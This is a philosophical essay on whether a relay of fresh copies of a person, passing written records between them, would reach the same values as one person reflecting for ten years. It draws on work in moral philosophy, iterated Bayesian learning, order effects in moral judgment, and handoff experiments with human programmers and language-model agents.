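In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discussed experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way. Nobody can find out what a durian tastes like by reading about it, for example. Some experiences also change what the person cares about, and Paul's main example is having a first child. Before the birth, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and by the time she knows, she may want different things. Other parents can tell her how it was for them, but Paul doubted that this settles what it would be worth to her, partly because she is a different person.

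A relay removes that last difficulty almost entirely, because its copies start out the same, and copy 2,001 can predict very accurately from the record that she would come to care more. But reading the record can't give her the experience that would make her care, and if Paul is right, she can't properly judge the new concern without it. She can have the experience herself if it fits into an afternoon, but not if the change takes years, as it does with raising a child or, perhaps, keeping pigs.

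Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) deals with slow changes, such as learning to love classical music. A student signs up for a music class because she wants to appreciate the music, though for now it puts her to sleep. She can't be acting on the value a music lover sees in it, because she doesn't see it yet, but she isn't there only for the grade either. Callard says she acts on a *proleptic* reason, one she recognises as a poor stand-in for the better reason she hopes to have later. In the first weeks she may have to promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. By the end of the year, if things go well, she listens because the music is beautiful. Callard considers the whole process rational and the student's new love of music her own achievement.

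Each copy in a relay is like a student training her ear who is always at her first lesson. Thousands of copies can try that lesson, note where it bored or confused them, and improve it for the next one, until it is extremely good. It might then achieve what a careless teacher needs a month for. But a student's ear improves because each day's listening builds on the last, and a copy can't build on listening that earlier copies did.

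Copy 2,001 could treat "a fifth" as Callard's student treats the music, as something whose point she doesn't fully see yet. She would then be rightly admitting that she understands it poorly. The student admits this too, but she has the rest of the year to improve her understanding, while the copy has only until midnight, when someone else takes over and has to make the same admission.

Shemmer argues that this kind of difficulty limits what Railton's fully informed adviser may recommend. He says the adviser can't reasonably want the actual person simply to find herself with a new desire, because that would be an inexplicable break in her mental life. The adviser can reasonably want her to adopt the desire after hearing the advice, but only if adopting it would then be rational for her. That requires a justification that she, or at least somebody she has reason to trust, could understand.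 What the adviser can reliably convey therefore limits what the adviser may want for her.

An adviser can easily pass on the advice to put down a glass of petrol that you think is gin, because you don't want to die and somebody can test the liquid. But suppose you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and your adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks tasting vanilla caused the preference without justifying it. Nothing you already want makes vanilla the rational choice, so the adviser can pass on only the fact that they like it. Sometimes the adviser can appeal to something you already want by claiming that a new experience brings a delight you know and would like to have again. Shemmer replies that nobody could verify, even in principle, that the two delights feel the same. He also thinks an adviser's tastes will keep changing, so they can't provide a stable basis for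 advice.

Shemmer's hardest case is a man whose hatred of gay people comes from his deepest feelings rather than from any theory. His informed self has been stranded for two weeks on an island with a gay man, has come to respect gay people, and wants the same change for him. Most of us think the change would make his life much better. But when the bigot hears about it, he has grounds to conclude only that the island drove his informed self mad. By Shemmer's argument, the informed self can't reasonably want the change for him. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this kind of theory or our ordinary idea of what is good for people. If we keep the theory, a person's good depends on her present stable desires and information that is, at least in principle, public.

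Shemmer writes about a person's own good, not about how much pigs matter, but a handoff closely resembles the disclosure he describes. The next copy gets a message from someone better informed and has to decide whether it is reasonable to adopt the recommendation. It would be reasonable to accept findings about pigs' nerves, or the news that the woman's own principles commit her to something she had overlooked. But a copy who spent the day with a sow and now wants to devote her life to pigs may look to the next copy much as the islander looked to the bigot.

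Unlike the bigot, the relay has an answer, because copy 2,001 can go and sit with the sow. She starts from the same state as copy 2,000, so if the same afternoon affects her in the same way, that is as good a check on a private experience as anyone could ask for. This largely answers Shemmer's point about verification, but it does less to answer the point about the ice cream. If twenty copies visit the sow and all come back at one half, they have shown that the visit reliably produces that figure in her, but a drug might do the same. She would still need a reason to think the visit made her see better, and by Shemmer's standard that reason would have to appeal to something she cared about before she went.

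The ten-year thinker has to justify her convictions less often. She may have to defend them to the original at the end, if the original has a say, but until then she can be moved by something she can't defend, live with it for a few years and see whether it lasts. Copies in the relay have to justify theirs at every handoff, which will filter out some passing enthusiasms and probably some real discoveries.

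### Accepting how a view was formed

A conviction might be a person's own even if nobody could have argued her into it, provided she has no complaint about how she got it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed when she paid attention to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her reflection must also be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired her ability to reflect. Christman's slightly different test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) is whether she would feel alienated from the attitude or could accept it as part of her life story, if she thought critically about it in a variety of conditions and with its history in view.

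Inherited views can meet this condition. A woman who learned from her parents that cruelty is wrong didn't choose her upbringing, but she can look back on how they taught her and find nothing to object to. Getting a view from a file needn't be worse, because if the original chose the relay, she consented to it more than any child consents to her education.

It is less clear which history copy 3,650 has to accept. She read the figure of a fifth in the morning, thought about it, and believed it by evening, and she would probably have no objection to that. But the view took ten years to form, and in that time one copy might have misread a study and another, tired of the question, might have rounded up. If she would object to those episodes on learning of them, her comfort with her own day's history shouldn't count for much. Christman asks only what she *would* think, so she needn't review all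 ten years. Somebody still has to estimate the answer, though, and her own word at midnight isn't enough, because people sometimes defend an altered answer as their own.

A relay also has trouble meeting the requirement of varied conditions. The copies can all report that they don't feel alienated from the figure, but they all start in the mood the original was in on a single morning. A view that seems fine to a well-rested woman in April might repel her when she is grieving or in love. The ten-year thinker would pass through many moods without anyone arranging it. A relay's designer would have to save the original's state on several days, in good times and bad, and show the finished record to copies from each day.

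The condition also applies only to attitudes a person has. A copy who reads "a fifth", believes it on trust and feels nothing may have only a belief about what the file recommends. She would then have no new attitude to pigs, and so no history of one to examine. If a copy does come to care about pigs, a bare verdict gives her no history to accept or resist. Arguments show her only what supports the view, which may not be what produced it. She would have to turn to the earlier copies' accounts of how they changed, which are the part of the record that does least to change a reader.

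## Whether a relay and one long reflection reach the same values

A fresh copy may take on most of what the previous copy came to believe and feel, and whatever she misses at one handoff may be too small to notice. But a ten-year relay has 3,649 handoffs. The small losses might cancel out, or they might leave the last copy with values far from those the ten-year thinker reaches.

### When the two must agree

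Let *s* stand for a person's state, meaning everything about her that affects how her reflection will continue. That includes her opinions and feelings, but also something as minor as a dislike of one author's tone, which may decide which of two books she opens next month. Call the original's saved state *s*₀. Three functions then describe a relay:

- Reflect(*s*) is the state in which someone ends a day that she began in state *s*.
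- Write(*s*) is the record that someone in state *s* leaves behind.
- Read(*s*₀, *r*) is the state of a fresh copy who has just read the record *r*.

The ten-year thinker needs only the first function, because she starts each day in the state in which she ended the last one. In a relay, whoever takes over from a copy in state *s* starts work in the state Read(*s*₀, Write(*s*)). The two methods must therefore agree if

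Read(*s*₀, Write(*s*)) = *s*

for every state *s* in which a day of the long reflection ends. Copy 2 then starts work exactly as the ten-year thinker starts her second day, so she ends it in the same state, and so on down the line.

Read literally, the equation is stricter than necessary. If the ten-year thinker remembers her lunch on day 40 and the copies don't, they can still reach the same values, as long as that lunch never affects her later reflection. The record only has to restore every part of the writer's state that affects later reflection. Unfortunately, the writer has to pick out those parts before the later reflection happens. She will probably write down the argument that changed her mind, but she may not think to mention that she has begun to distrust a zoologist she used to admire.

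Chance may also affect where she ends up, since a remark she overhears can start a new line of thought. A relay that met the condition would then be as likely as continuous reflection to reach each ending, although any two runs could still end differently. The two methods could also agree without meeting the condition if errors at different handoffs cancelled out, but we shouldn't count on that without a reason to expect it.

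A designer wouldn't want to meet the condition in full, though. Exhaustion and loneliness also affect later reflection, and a record that restored them in every copy would reproduce the breakdown that the relay was meant to prevent. The designer wants the record to restore growth but not damage, so someone has to decide whether a change is growth or damage, such as when the woman loses patience with people who make excuses for eating meat.

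### Small losses that never wash out

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what happens when the condition fails slightly. It reduces a person's view to a single number. The original starts at 0, and each one-day episode of reflection closes 5 percent of her remaining distance to 1. The ten-year thinker is at 0.05 after one day, past 0.5 after two weeks and at 0.99 after a hundred days.

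In the relay, a fresh copy reads the view that her predecessor recorded, *x*, but moves only a share *k* of the way from the original's view to the recorded one. Since the original stands at 0, the copy starts the day at *kx*. By night she has reached

*kx* + 0.05(1 − *kx*) = 0.05 + 0.95*kx*.

The relay stops making progress when a copy ends her day exactly where the previous copy ended hers, which happens at

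*x* = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95*k*).

The table gives this settling point for several values of *k*. The last column is for a relay with ten-day episodes, assuming a copy still takes over the same share when she reads.

| Share *k* taken over at each handoff | Settling point, one-day episodes | Settling point, ten-day episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
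| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

With *k* = 0.9 and one-day episodes, the relay nearly levels off at 0.34 after a month. Each of the other 3,620 copies reads 0.34, starts the day at 0.31 because of the handoff, and spends the day getting back to 0.34, so running the relay for a hundred years wouldn't take it noticeably further.

A loss of 1 percent does so much harm because each handoff takes it from the whole distance the relay has covered, while a day's reflection closes only 5 percent of the remaining gap, which is a tiny step once the gap is small. To settle at 0.99, the copies could lose only about 0.05 percent at each handoff. Longer episodes help because the copies make more progress between losses, but they also give each copy more time to drift or break down.

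The share *k* probably also differs between parts of a view. A copy may accept nearly everything the record contains about pigs' nerves (*k* = 0.99) but take on only half of her predecessor's sympathy for pigs (*k* = 0.5). The relay would then settle at 0.84 on the facts and 0.10 on the sympathy. If both developed at the same rate in the ten-year thinker, she would never pass through that combination. So we can't assume that the relay's conclusion is what she would have thought at an earlier stage. It might be the conclusion of a different person, who knows a great deal about pigs but doesn't care much about them.

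Copies who understood this could try to correct for it. Each could add the amount her own view moved during the day to the recorded figure, instead of replacing that figure with her view. With *k* = 0.9, the recorded figure would level off at about 1.11, because a copy who reads 1.11 starts the day at 1 and moves no further. The last copy would then hold the same view as the ten-year thinker, but only because she had read an exaggerated figure that none of the copies who wrote it believed. The correction also requires a view that the copies can express as a number, and it is hard to see how anyone could record a sympathy at 111 percent of its full strength.

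### Two places to settle

In that model, a bad handoff slows the relay down and stops it short. It can do more harm if reflection can settle on more than one view. Suppose that during an ordinary day, any view below 0.5 falls to 0 and any view above 0.5 rises to 1. Moral opinions might behave like this because people arrange their lives around them. Someone who eats pork every day has a reason not to look closely at pig farms, which goes away if they give up pork.

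Suppose the original's view starts at 0.3 and an unusual first day pushes it to 0.6 by evening. The ten-year thinker wakes up at 0.6 and goes on to 1. In a relay with *k* = 0.6, the next copy starts at 0.3 + 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.48, just under the line, and falls to 0 by night. If she read slightly better, with *k* = 0.7, she would start at 0.51 and go on to 1 instead.

Slower reflection makes the relay's position worse. If a day closes only 5 percent of the gap, a copy who starts at 0.51 reaches only 0.53, and the next handoff drops her successor to 0.46. To keep every later copy above the line, *k* would have to be about 0.89 or more. At *k* = 0.9, the relay would stay around 0.54, but uninterrupted reflection would never settle there.

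The model gives the same results whatever pushed the view to 0.6 on the first day. Copy 1 may have noticed something true about how pigs suffer, or she may have watched a forged video. In either case, the ten-year thinker ends up at 1 and the relay with *k* = 0.6 goes back to 0. The same pull toward the original's view that filters out corruption also blocks growth. An actual reader could do better than the model by checking the video, but this works only for changes that rest on evidence she can check.

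Others have proposed using fresh copies because they resist change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to its founding values for millions of years, suggests that the institution could start a reset AI system or brain emulation whenever it faced an unfamiliar or important decision. The reset mind would have had no chance to drift, and would need to learn only what the decision required. The institution could also start several copies, inform them in different ways, let some advise on how to inform the others, and have them all discuss the decision, so that the result depended less on how any one copy was informed.

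The report also lists warning signs, such as a system endorsing something that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. A cautious institution could respond by keeping its systems away from whatever led to that endorsement, and in the extreme case by halting progress in philosophy. That is reasonable for someone who wants to preserve a set of values, but the woman wants to find out what her values would become, and they may well become something she would reject this morning.

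### Chains of Bayesian learners

Cognitive scientists have a more general theory of what happens when one learner's output becomes the next learner's input, a process they call *iterated learning*. They developed the theory mainly to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. It bears on the relay because individual learning and cumulative culture are both, in an abstract sense, searches through a space of possible explanations, as Ferdinand and Perfors (2020) point out in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*.

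*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains in which every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a *prior*, her probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data. She sees data from the previous learner and updates the prior to a *posterior*, her probabilities after seeing the data. She then adopts a hypothesis and produces data for the next learner.

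Suppose each learner adopts a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities in her posterior, so that she adopts a hypothesis with a 70 percent posterior probability 70 percent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, after enough handoffs, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis then equals her prior, the probability she gave it before seeing anything, whatever the first learner believed.

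The central step of the proof is short. If the previous learner's hypothesis *h* came from the prior, then the data *d* she produces will have just the frequencies that the next learner expects. Averaging that learner's posterior over those data gives back the prior:

Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = P(*h*), summing over all possible data *d*.

So once the distribution of hypotheses in the chain matches the prior, it continues to match. The chain reaches this distribution from any starting point, as long as any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other. Every learner applies the prior, but the first learner's knowledge enters the chain only once.

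Griffiths and Kalish's example with two languages shows how quickly a chain of learners can lose the influence of its starting point. Learners think the first language 60 percent likely before they see any data. Each sees one object and whether the previous learner named it. If the languages agree about half the objects, speakers make mistakes 5 percent of the time, and the first learner speaks the second language, their formula gives the next learner a 36 percent chance of speaking the first language. The chance is 50 percent after two handoffs and 59 percent after five, when the original speaker's language has almost no effect. Giving each learner more data would slow this down, but the chance would still settle at 60 percent.

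The theorem assumes that all the learners have the same prior, and fresh copies fit that assumption far better than human generations do. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard for the learner to adopt, which for the relay means whatever makes a view about pigs easy or hard for the woman as she was this morning to accept. If her copies also met the other assumptions, the ten years would be wasted, because the last copy's view would be a random draw from the opinions that the original already found plausible.

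If learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random, the chain can amplify a slight preference. In the same two-language example, about 95 percent of the learners end up with the first language for any prior between 50 and 95 percent in its favour. A relay in which copies mark the likelier answer as settled could do the same to the woman's slight leanings, so that late copies are nearly unanimous about something on which she was almost undecided.

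A chain can also fail to return to the prior because it gets stuck. Griffiths and Kalish call a hypothesis a *sink* if every learner who receives data from someone holding it adopts it too. When there are several sinks, the chain ends in whichever one it enters first. In a relay, the answer Christiano describes, which leads every reader to repeat it, would be a sink. So would a perfectly clear verdict that no copy feels entitled to reopen, and that verdict would last whether or not the copy who wrote it had thought carefully.

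The biggest difference comes from new evidence. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) reports two earlier results by Beppu and Griffiths about learners who also observe the world for themselves. If teachers pass on only examples, which pupils can't tell apart from their own observations, a learner at the end of a long chain does no better than she would with her own observations alone. But if each teacher passes on her whole posterior and the pupil uses it as her new prior, the pupil in effect receives everything that anyone before her in the chain has observed, so late learners find the right answer however little each of them sees.

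Whalen and colleagues studied the cases in between. In their model, a learner sorts eight objects into two groups of four. She sees the correct group for a few objects and is told how the previous learner sorted all eight, but not how confident that learner was. The number of errors falls over the first few generations and then levels off, often before anyone sorts every object correctly. Their experiment with human learners gave broadly similar results. A relay whose record contained only each copy's best current answer could get stuck in the same way.

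Copies can write down their degrees of confidence, but each reader must then start from the recorded confidence and put aside her own earlier opinion. This is hard because every copy wakes up with that opinion. In an invented example, the original thinks it four times as likely that pigs can't dread tomorrow's pain as that they can. Each of ten copies then finds a new, independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if pigs can dread it. If every copy starts from the recorded odds, the tenth ends up at 2¹⁰/4, or 256 to 1 in favour of dread. But if every copy after the first also allows for her own doubts, which the recorded odds already include, the relay counts the same doubts ten times and the tenth copy ends up at 1,024 to 1 against dread.

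It's also unclear how far a day's thinking counts as new evidence. Two copies who try the same thought experiment will react in the same way, so they would need instructions in the record to do different work. The guarantee that a chain with good records finds the right answer also assumes that there is one. If how much a pig's pain matters is partly up to the woman, careful records can preserve the relay's earlier work, but the theory doesn't determine what conclusion the relay should reach.

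### Order effects in a single mind

The order in which people consider moral questions affects their answers even when nobody interrupts them, so it isn't settled where the ten-year thinker, who has served as the standard so far, would end up. The best evidence for this order effect comes from experiments on professional philosophers.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people saw pairs of well-known moral puzzles. They found that the order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people, and that it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This counts against what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the *expertise defense*, the argument that studies of untrained people tell us little about the judgments of trained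 philosophers.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other story was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants rated how good or bad each action was on a scale from 1 to 7.

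The instructions told half of the participants to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and considering how they might respond to different versions of the story. These participants couldn't answer for at least fifteen seconds. They took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds on the first story instead of 49.

Among people who read Switch first, 24 percent gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45 percent of those who read Push first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. Most people's view of pushing the hiker hardly depended on the order, but they judged the switch more harshly if they had just condemned the push. The order effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers, people who reflected, philosophers who already knew these puzzles, or those who said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand. It seemed larger among professors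 who specialised in ethics, with 26 percent in one order and 56 percent in the other, though the difference from other philosophers could have been due to chance.

Reflection did change people's answers. Only 39 percent of those who reflected gave both stories the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the rest. But reflection didn't make the answers depend any less on the order of the stories.

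Wording affected the answers even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32 percent when they were described as lives saved.

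The results for principles were weaker the second time. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers who read the stories in one order and 46 percent who read them in the other endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, which is no real difference. Which stories they read still affected their view of another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them at a distance. So there is good evidence that order can change a philosopher's judgment of a case, but mixed evidence that it can change her principles.

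Ten years is much longer than 98 seconds, and the experiments don't show whether the difference between the two groups would have lasted a week. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from the effect of order. Someone who reflected for ten years could return to both stories many times, in both orders, until it no longer mattered which came first. But she might also choose what to read next based on an early judgment, and a small difference on the first day could then grow. The experiments do show that training and a minute or two of careful thought are not enough to remove the effect.

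The effects of order and wording are a particular concern for a relay. Someone who reflects for ten years meets any two cases for the first time only once. Thousands of copies may each meet them for the first time in the order the record presents them, and each copy will be about as susceptible to that order as the last. If the record describes a child's broken leg before a pig's, every copy will judge the pig after the child. Wording may also matter, since "a fifth as much as a child's" and "four-fifths less than a child's" mean the same thing but may strike a reader differently. A designer can rearrange the record much more easily than she could rearrange ten years of someone's life, but first she has to know which orders and phrases matter.

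### Whether ideal reflection has one ending

Order effects might occur only because people haven't thought for long enough. If everyone's reflection eventually led to the same values, the woman's possible decades would differ only in how quickly she reached them. Michael Smith defended a strong form of this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999), Smith wanted to reconcile the belief that moral statements are objective with the belief that they motivate people, although what motivates someone depends on her desires. His solution appeals to the desires that a fully rational agent would have about what the actual person should do. If fully rational agents all wanted different things, it would be hard to call the result objective.

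Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that two separate claims in Smith's book aren't adequately justified. The first is that statements about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. The second is that we can have some confidence that they would. Even if Sobel is right, it doesn't follow that people would diverge.

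In subjects like mathematics, people start with different hunches about what is obviously true, revise them to fit together, and usually end up agreeing. Perhaps their desires would also converge if they made them equally coherent. But the comparison seems weakest where the woman needs it. Someone who rejects a proof has made a mistake that others can point to. If two people know everything about pigs and one cares more about them, it's hard to say what mistake the one who cares less has made. Learning more facts will correct desires that rest on false beliefs, but it may not settle how someone should trade off two things she values for their own sake.

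Even making one's views coherent leaves a lot open. Suppose the woman is drawn to the principle that equal pain counts equally, and is also sure that she should save one child before several pigs. She can't keep both without a further reason for the difference. She may end up counting pigs almost like children if she gives more weight to simple principles, or at a tenth if she gives more weight to her firm judgments about cases. How she weighs the two might depend on which book she read first. Either way, she would probably approve of how she had reasoned, because it led to the values she now has. The relay's last copy would approve of her own reasoning for the same reason, so their approval can't settle which of them reasoned properly.

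Forethought leaves the matter open in its report. It thinks all institutions willing to pursue philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. This could happen if careful thinkers discover moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, or if agents with different values find reasons to cooperate across a very large universe. Forethought also thinks most humans might come to fairly similar views if they thought for long enough. It doesn't put probabilities on these possibilities.

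The relay needs agreement only among the woman's possible decades of reflection, not among all rational beings. Agreement among her decades is more likely because they all begin with the same person, and they could agree even if she and a Roman emperor never would. Still, the order effects give some reason to doubt that they would agree on questions where she feels torn, which are the questions she would want the ten years for.

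Even if all careful reflection led to the same values, that wouldn't ensure that a relay reaches them. In the first model, reflection has the same endpoint from every starting point, but the relay still stops at 0.34 when each handoff loses a tenth of the view. Arguing that all careful reflection leads to the same truth therefore gives no reason to trust a relay unless the copies can also pass on their progress, or a single copy can finish reflecting in one day.

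### Missing one of several endings

If simulated decades of reflection end in different views, it is harder to say what the relay should match. Suppose a hundred decades are simulated, and the woman is healthy and well informed in all of them. In sixty, she concludes that a pig's pain counts for about half as much as a child's, and in the other forty, about a tenth. Someone who ran only one decade and got a tenth would probably accept that as her considered view. They could hardly then reject a relay for reaching a tenth just because most decades end at a half.

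A relay can still settle on a view that none of the hundred decades supports, such as a fifth. It may be stuck there like the relay in the second model, which hovered at 0.54 because its handoffs held it between two stable views. Any copy who could keep thinking for a few more weeks would leave that position. Even if a fifth looks like a sensible compromise, it would need a separate justification, for instance that the woman herself, on learning how her decades divide, would want to split the difference.

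A relay might also reach one of her possible conclusions for the wrong reason. Suppose that every relay started from her saved state ends at a tenth, because the decades of reflection that end at a half do so through slow changes of feeling that the record can't convey. She might well have reached a tenth by herself, but a half was more likely, and the relays never reach it. This may not matter much if the purpose is to find one view that she could reasonably hold. But if the purpose is to learn what she would probably come to think, the relay is biased, and nobody could discover that from a single run.

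How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a farming reform is worth its cost if a pig's pain counts for at least a twentieth of a child's. The reform passes that test in all hundred decades, and also under a relay that ends at a fifth, though none of the decades ends there. Now suppose the reform costs more and is worth it only if a pig's pain counts for more than a quarter of a child's. It fails under the relay and in the forty decades that end at a tenth, but the woman would more likely than not have come to support it.

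## What handoffs lose in practice

The value of *k*, the share that each copy takes over at a handoff, was invented, and nobody can measure the real value until someone can simulate a person. The closest evidence comes from people and AI programs that had to continue unfinished work from someone else's notes.

### Ten minutes each

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes a relay with human players. Ought was a research organisation looking for ways to use machine learning to support deliberation, and it wanted to know how far people can solve hard problems piecemeal. The first player got a mathematical programming puzzle from the website Project Euler, a shared document for notes and a window for writing code. After ten minutes, a new player took over the document and the code, and this continued until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

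103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five players, and solved four in about 48 hours of work. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The relay spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, so many of the unsolved ones had probably had less time than one person might have needed. The experimenters concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at such puzzles, and noted that they hadn't made a rigorous comparison.

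The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one puzzle. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and nobody had fixed it by the time the last player stopped. The program had become too big for anyone to search properly in a ten-minute turn. These players could at least test a final answer on the website. The copies would have no similar way to catch a wrong figure if copy 12 misread a study of pigs' nerves.

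Good notes made a big difference. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading sometimes took their whole ten-minute turn. They got furthest when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that anyone could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Ought listed three habits that seemed to help: spending part of a turn tidying up for the next player, writing tests for parts of the solution, and keeping a list of tasks. But it said it had not yet learned anything substantial about which strategies work best.

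Players also needed several attempts before they began to focus on helping the next player instead of getting as far as possible themselves. Each copy gets only one attempt, but the original could practise before anyone saves her state, and every copy would then start with the skill.

Two of the other difficulties that Ought reported would mostly disappear with copies. The players differed greatly in skill, and some could not have solved the problems alone, so it was hard to tell whether the handoffs caused a failure. They were also mostly strangers, who couldn't be confident that earlier players had made no mistakes. Copies all have the same ability and know how careful their predecessors tend to be. But if 41 different programmers can miss a faulty line, 41 copies of one programmer will probably do worse, because they all have the same blind spots.

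### Better wheels without better understanding

A self-contained task lets a player contribute without knowing what the contribution is for. In 2019, cultural evolution researcher Maxime Derex and colleagues showed how much a chain of people can achieve without any of them understanding the whole. They gave French university students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts to make it roll down a one-metre track faster. The next student saw the last two arrangements and their results, and continued from there.

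Over chains of five students, the wheel's average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The fifth students in the chains scored no better than the first, at about four and a half out of ten.

In other chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. These chains did not build noticeably faster wheels, and understanding again hardly changed along the chain. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies when it starts to roll. Most students who inherited a relevant theory got one that covered only one of these factors. They understood that factor better than students without a theory did, but understood the other worse, probably because they had tried fewer kinds of wheel.

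The arguments in a relay's record could narrow the copies' thinking in the same way. For example, a copy who reads that a child's pain matters more than a pig's because of dread may spend her day refining the estimate of dread without asking whether pigs grieve.

The students could keep improvements they didn't understand because a timer showed which wheels were faster. Nothing comparable shows a copy that counting a pig's pain as a fifth of a child's is better than counting it as a quarter, but the copies could invent a substitute. Suppose they list the original's firm verdicts on 200 cases, such as whether to save one child or three pigs, and adjust a formula to fit them. Each copy changes one number and keeps the change if the fit improves. A few years later, the formula fits 190 of the verdicts and sets the pig's weight at a fifth.

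The last copy can see the score and approve of the method, but neither she nor any earlier copy can say why the answer is a fifth and not a quarter, except that a fifth fits better. That reason may be enough if the woman only wants a summary of her present verdicts. But she wanted ten years of reflection partly because some of those verdicts might be wrong, and she can't learn which ones from a formula that scores well by matching them. If the relay's answer improves in this way, she has reason to rely on it, much as a student could rely on the fastest wheel. It is harder to call it a value she endorses on reflection, because nobody has considered the reasons for it.

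### What survives retelling

Most of a moral record is prose, and prose changes when people or programs rewrite it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. They gave it a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh instance of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and the chain continued for 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

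Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in one text, a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate three libraries. On average, about nine details survived and the story shrank to around 50 words, with most of the loss in the first twenty steps. The name of the city survived in every chain. Hedges, quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps.

Another test used ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, which gave the same facts in tones ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness ratings initially ran from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale, but after 100 steps all of them were close to 4.4, so a reader at the end could hardly tell a guess from a near certainty. This is a problem for a relay, because copies can build on one another's evidence properly only if they know how confident their predecessors were. Writing "70 percent" instead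 of "probably" might help, though the percentages in the library story didn't last long either.

The result closest to the woman's problem comes from a text about how organisations should handle personal data. It described three views that people hold and said that every approach has costs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59 percent of the texts still mentioned the trade-off. The later texts also tended to present a framework with a set of principles instead of describing what different people think. In a relay, a copy's note that she feels torn between two ways of measuring suffering could similarly become a statement that two factors determine how much suffering matters, and later copies would never learn that she was torn.

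Ghafouri and Ferrara also had people read either an original text or one that had been through the 100 steps. Those who read the processed texts found them more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts and noticed less balance. If copies react the same way, the last copy may approve of the record more readily because it no longer contains the doubts.

A careful relay would not lose content this fast. Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model and asked it for the important parts at every step, which invites it to shorten the text. QACI copies each answer word for word into the next question, so nothing changes unless a copy edits it. But much of the copies' job is to edit, and an instruction to improve the record is very loose. In chains of 50 steps, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that texts drifted more strongly towards a model's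 own preferred style under loose instructions, such as to take inspiration from the text, than when the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning.

### Programs that start again from notes

The closest experiment to a comparison of a relay with continuous reflection is also about language models. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials and that one button starts a short countdown. Each attempt, or life, earns between zero and five marks. The layout changes between lives, but the rules stay the same.

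In the continuous version, one AI agent played eight lives and kept everything it had seen and written. In the relay, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. That limit was enough, because the designer fit all the rules of each game into a note within it, and agents who read that note nearly always won.

All six models that Liu tested learned less in the relay. By its eighth life, the relay had progressed about as far as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives, depending on the model. Between 19 and 48 percent of what an agent gained from its own history was not passed on through the notes.

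Liu then investigated where the loss came from by varying what the agents could read. The table gives the average scores in the later lives for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models, on the ten games where it lost most.

| Who plays | What the player has from earlier lives | What the writer of the note could read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The last note and one life | 1.65 |
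| A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The last note and every life so far | 3.47 |
| A new agent each life | The complete record | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent throughout | Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |

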